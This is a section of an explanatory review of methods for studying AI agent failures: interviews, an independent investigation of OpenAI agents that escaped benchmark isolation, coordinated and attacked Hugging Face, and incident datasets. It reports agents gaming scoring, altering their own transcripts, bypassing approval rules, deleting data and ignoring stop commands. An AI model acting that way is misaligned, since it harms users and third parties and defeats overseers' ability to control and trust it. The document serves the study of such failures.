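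These productivity studies didn't measure approval, and misjudging working time doesn't prove that people misjudge how carefully they review. But the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their time even though they were experts and had just finished the tasks. An employee at the end of a shift is in no better position to estimate how many wrong refunds were approved, since nobody noticed they were wrong.

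### Reasons are easier to learn than rates

Researchers who rely on interviews can reply that much of this criticism misses their purpose, which is to learn why people work as they do rather than how many work that way. Pan and colleagues present their findings as evidence of how practitioners approach agents "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". Dhanorkar and colleagues call their study exploratory. Salerno and colleagues used their survey to see whether the patterns from the interviews appeared in a larger group.

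The reply is good, but it also means that readers should not quote the 68% as the share of all agents that stop within ten steps. People repeat the percentages in an abstract more often than the caveats in the methods section.

The same behaviour can need different fixes depending on the reason for it. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved requests with little scrutiny. One had seen too many similar requests, another was in a hurry to deliver, and a third trusted the sandbox around the agent. All three would appear in a log as quick approvals. The first needs fewer requests, the second needs more time, and the third may need no change as long as the sandbox works.

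People can be wrong about their reasons too. Someone who has stopped noticing the details of a familiar request may sincerely blame a deadline. Some explanations come from the researchers rather than the participants, such as the suggestion that small tasks made monitoring unnecessary. These are hypotheses to test, for example by comparing how often the same developers watch short and long runs.

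The retailer can use interviews in the same way. If six employees approve refunds, it can interview all of them, so it doesn't need to sample. The interviewer should not be their manager and should promise not to reveal who said what. With only six people, the interviewer must also leave out details that would identify someone.

Interviewers should open a request that the employee approved that morning and ask what they looked at first, what they ignored and what would have made them refuse. This works better than asking whether they read requests carefully, because most employees will say yes. The record of what was on the screen helps the employee remember and lets the interviewer notice when an answer mentions information that wasn't there.

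Suppose four of the six employees say that they compare the amount with what is normal and open the customer's email only if the amount looks high. Their answers don't show how many wrong refunds they miss, but they suggest planting refunds for a normal amount but the wrong product, since employees who stop those are reading more than they think.

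## Learning from incidents and case studies

Interviews reveal only what people noticed and still remember. After a real failure, an investigator can start from records made before anyone knew something was wrong, and sometimes finds a fault that no one had tested for. Several such cases and two large collections of them are now public.

### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in environments that should have kept them apart. Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and by then Hugging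 Face had contacted the FBI.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to find out what the agents had done. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators had not seen that report and did not check its claims.

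The investigators worked from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell how many agents had stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board for any purpose. The investigators then found that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the attack had quickly joined in.

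To check how complete the new set was, they also drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the recorded actions covered a little over 90% of it.

Other weaknesses were harder to repair. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, because when agents influence one another, the order of events is a clue to who persuaded whom. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

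The investigators revised some conclusions as they gathered more data. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of a shared project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent organising much of the work.

The explanation for the break-in also changed. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the way the instructions required, and agents stuck on an impossible task looked for another way to get a passing score. If this explanation is right, removing the impossible tasks might prevent similar break-ins, whereas locking away the solutions would do little.

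Nobody has tested that diagnosis. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use, so they could not repeat the runs with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still tried to cheat. Before the investigation, METR published a list of what a full inquiry would need, which The Decoder summarises. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

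| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
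| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The three investigators could not read the transcripts themselves, since each often ran to millions of tokens. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check, and they missed some errors for a long time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the agents may seem better intentioned than they were.

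GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was analysing. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have recognised one. The analysis would score 0 for shared technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

### How independent the investigation was

Critics argue that the terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how well OpenAI's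 safeguards had worked.

OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. Critics say the investigators had a reason to be gentle, because OpenAI decides whether to invite them again. Some critics want outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of US air-accident investigators, by law if necessary.

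Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

They consider it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still investigating. A narrow early inquiry can also give the public basic facts months before a full one would finish. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. METR took no payment except the credits, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had complained about.

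These terms were better than those METR (2025) worked under when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, when a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the text. In 2026 the investigators secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

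Despite the restrictions, the agents' own messages make clear that hundreds of them cooperated, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this. But the report is not evidence that the safeguards were adequate or that the attack was an isolated event, because the investigators had agreed not to examine either question. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

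The retailer's contract with its supplier should therefore cover incidents as well as audits. It should specify who decides the period and questions an investigation covers, and what an outside investigator may publish.

### A system whose checks kept passing

Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, but many failures have no victim in a position to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 such failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as preparing an evening digest, and sent the results to its owner by chat. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks on its rules and settings, yet all the automated indicators stayed normal while the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The cases date from 9 April to 2 June 2026.

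People found about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd while using the product, such as a digest that seemed shallow or had not arrived. Wu now spends half an hour a week looking at the product as a user would, with no programming allowed.

One failure began when a faulty character caused a request to be rejected. A logging mistake then saved the error messages where the system stored news. A language model read them, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the owner. There was no crisis at the time, and the real attack came later. No alarm went off because each component had worked as designed.

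Diagnostic tools can mislead an investigator in a similar way. In the longest failure, a backup did not work for 60 days. Wu spent weeks testing six wrong explanations, partly because the operating system was silently blocking the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the log recorded this as normal. The retailer's log should therefore distinguish "no earlier refund found" from "refund history could not be opened".

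Checks can also pass without testing anything. Wu found 67 that had passed every time for months without running any code. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the check for it still passed. Wu now tests every new check by causing the fault it is supposed to catch, much as the retailer plants wrong refunds to test its employees.

For each failure, Wu looked for a trigger, a flaw that spread the damage and a gap that hid it. In the kettle case, the trigger was the phrase "my last order". The flaw was that the agent chose the most recent order without asking, and the gap was an approval screen that left out the customer's email. The retailer can fix the flaw and the gap, but removing only the trigger achieves little because other customers will write equally ambiguous emails.

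Wu also found that the system's regular audit would have prevented none of the first 15 failures and given a partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them. Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from recurring but do not predict new ones.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks because it follows largely from how the cases were chosen. Any failure the audit caught in advance would not have gone unnoticed, so it would not be among the 15. Wu acknowledges the same problem with the 4,286 software tests, since the study shows which failures they missed but not how many they stopped.

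Wu also built, owns and operates the system, and wrote the paper with Claude, which had helped build the system and write the incident reports. No independent person checked how they classified the failures. The 70% is a rough estimate, and a less attentive owner might have noticed fewer problems. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, so others can at least check the details.

### What users could see, stop and undo

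Comparing many cases makes researchers less dependent on one builder's account. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew on two public databases with 3,754 records of AI incidents, based mostly on news reports. They selected 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 kinds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

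They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and a car's driver-assistance system. In 453 of the incidents, the user took part in everything the system contributed. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed, which is closer to the retailer's case. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, agent took the lead |
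|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| An error goes unnoticed until it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| Users don't know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 25 |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Users see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
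| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Users come to depend on the agent in an unhealthy way | 54 | 5 |
| A permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Users can't tell what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

The largest difference was in how often users noticed the failure too late, which happened in 22% of the incidents where the agent took the lead and 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

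In some incidents, users could not see what an agent was doing or could not stop it. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. A director at Meta watched an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw delete her emails and ignore the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

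The harm could also fall on people who had never used the agent. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waiting list, and it could not restore their place.

Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its programming agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. Kiro then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration, and the export required no approval. The retailer can test for both failures by checking whether its agent has its own account, without any employee's privileges, and whether any tool can send out customer data without passing an approval gate.

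Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model. Their examples make this plausible. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent without the ability to pay would have returned a list.

But the collection can't establish how much the set-up matters, because the incidents also differ in model, task and year. Most incidents in which the agent took the lead come from later years, when systems were more capable. Wang and colleagues propose settling the question by keeping the model and task fixed and varying only the set-up.

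Both databases also lack facts that such a comparison needs, and Wang and colleagues list five of them. The retailer could easily supply these five facts for the kettle refund.

| Missing field | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| How autonomously the agent was working | Alone, except for refunds above €100 |
| Actions between the last human input and the harm | One: the payment came directly after the approval |
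| Whether a checkpoint existed | Yes, and an employee approved the refund |
| Whether anyone could undo the outcome | Only if the customer returned the money |
| Who bore the harm | The retailer |

If thousands of reports included these entries, researchers could at least separate failures where the action bypassed a gate from failures where a person approved it, and the two kinds need different fixes.

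### Failures in users' own words

News reports tend to cover severe failures. *Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October 2026, used a source closer to everyday work, namely 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They left out posts about agents that simply lacked the ability to do the job. The labelling took four steps:

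1. The researchers collected 120 posts that described such failures, 15 from each forum, and drafted a set of categories.
2. A language model, GPT-5.1, read samples of up to 16,350 posts and suggested categories that were missing. The researchers reviewed the suggestions and added six, which brought the total to 23.
3. The model labelled the whole collection, and the researchers kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.
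4. Two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers, then agreed on a final answer for each.

The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On average across the categories, 95% of its labels matched the researchers' answers, but it found only 66% of the failures. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose 70 of the 95 test posts from those the model had labelled and only 25 at random. The model found failures in fewer than 3% of all posts, so 25 random posts would rarely include a failure it had missed completely.

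The most common complaint, made in 15% of the reports, was that agents kept running without making progress. Another 13% were about agents that ignored an explicit instruction, and 11.5% were about agents that departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

Users complained more often that an agent had failed to ask before a consequential action (276 reports) than that it had asked unnecessarily (81). In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures, so people may not bother to post about them. The difference in reports therefore does not prove that agents ask too seldom.

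The follow-up also tested how well people remember failures. When the researchers asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios from five categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. At least one participant had experienced each category. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The retailer will therefore learn more from employees by showing them examples of failures than by asking whether anything has gone wrong lately.

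How often a failure category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so their ranking is imprecise, which would make any real relation look weaker. Still, the result gives no support for using the number of posts to measure how common a failure is.

Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 had experienced an agent exposing private information. Such leaks may be rare, or users may seldom find out about them.

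### Why incident counts are not failure rates

A failure enters a public collection only if somebody notices it, publishes it and attributes it to the agent. Suppose agents carry out N runs, and a share p of them fail in a particular way. If people notice a share q of those failures, publish a share s of the ones they notice and blame the agent in a share b of the published cases, the expected number of entries is

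N · p · q · s · b.

The collection contains only the product of five values. One of them is the failure rate, p, which nobody can work out without knowing the other four. Those four differ greatly between kinds of failure, as an invented example illustrates.

| In one million runs | Agent deletes a database | Agent refunds the wrong item |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 100% | 10% |
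| Share of those published | 50% | 0.1% |
| Share of those blamed on the agent | 90% | 50% |
| Expected entries | 9 | 0.5 |

Wrong refunds are 500 times as common as deletions here, but deletions produce 18 times as many entries. A retailer that placed its approval gates according to the entries would sensibly protect its database but overlook its refunds.

Blame is uncertain even in well-documented cases. An employee approved the refund for the wrong appliance, so the retailer might record it as human error, in which case it would never reach a database of AI incidents. The Amazon outage could instead be classed as a mistake in managing access. Wang and colleagues excluded 68 candidates because the harm had not arisen between an agent and the people dealing with it, but other researchers might have used a different criterion.

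Their search also missed some incidents. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 it found are about three quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the collection is a better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to how many failures there are.

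Trends are equally hard to interpret. On Reddit, complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months. Agents may have become better at following them, but the share would also have fallen if agents had not improved and other complaints had increased.

Incident counts are also hard to compare between suppliers, because a widely used agent will collect more incidents than a rarely used one. Such comparisons also put open companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts, which resulted in a 91-page account of its agents' misbehaviour. A buyer who simply counted published failures would favour a competitor that had investigated nothing.

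Builders who describe their own systems can supply details that outsiders can't get, such as Wu's 60-day search for the cause of a failed backup. But they also choose which failures to investigate and how to classify them. Their accounts are most useful when readers can repeat the test. The retailer, for example, can try to restore its own backup without knowing how often backups fail in other systems.

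The retailer can calculate an error rate for its own agent because it knows how many refunds went through without trouble. If staff recheck 300 randomly chosen refunds and find three mistakes, the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. Three customer complaints over the same period would show only that at least three refunds had gone wrong. Wu recommends that every incident report also state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If it is usually customers who notice, the retailer should check more refunds.
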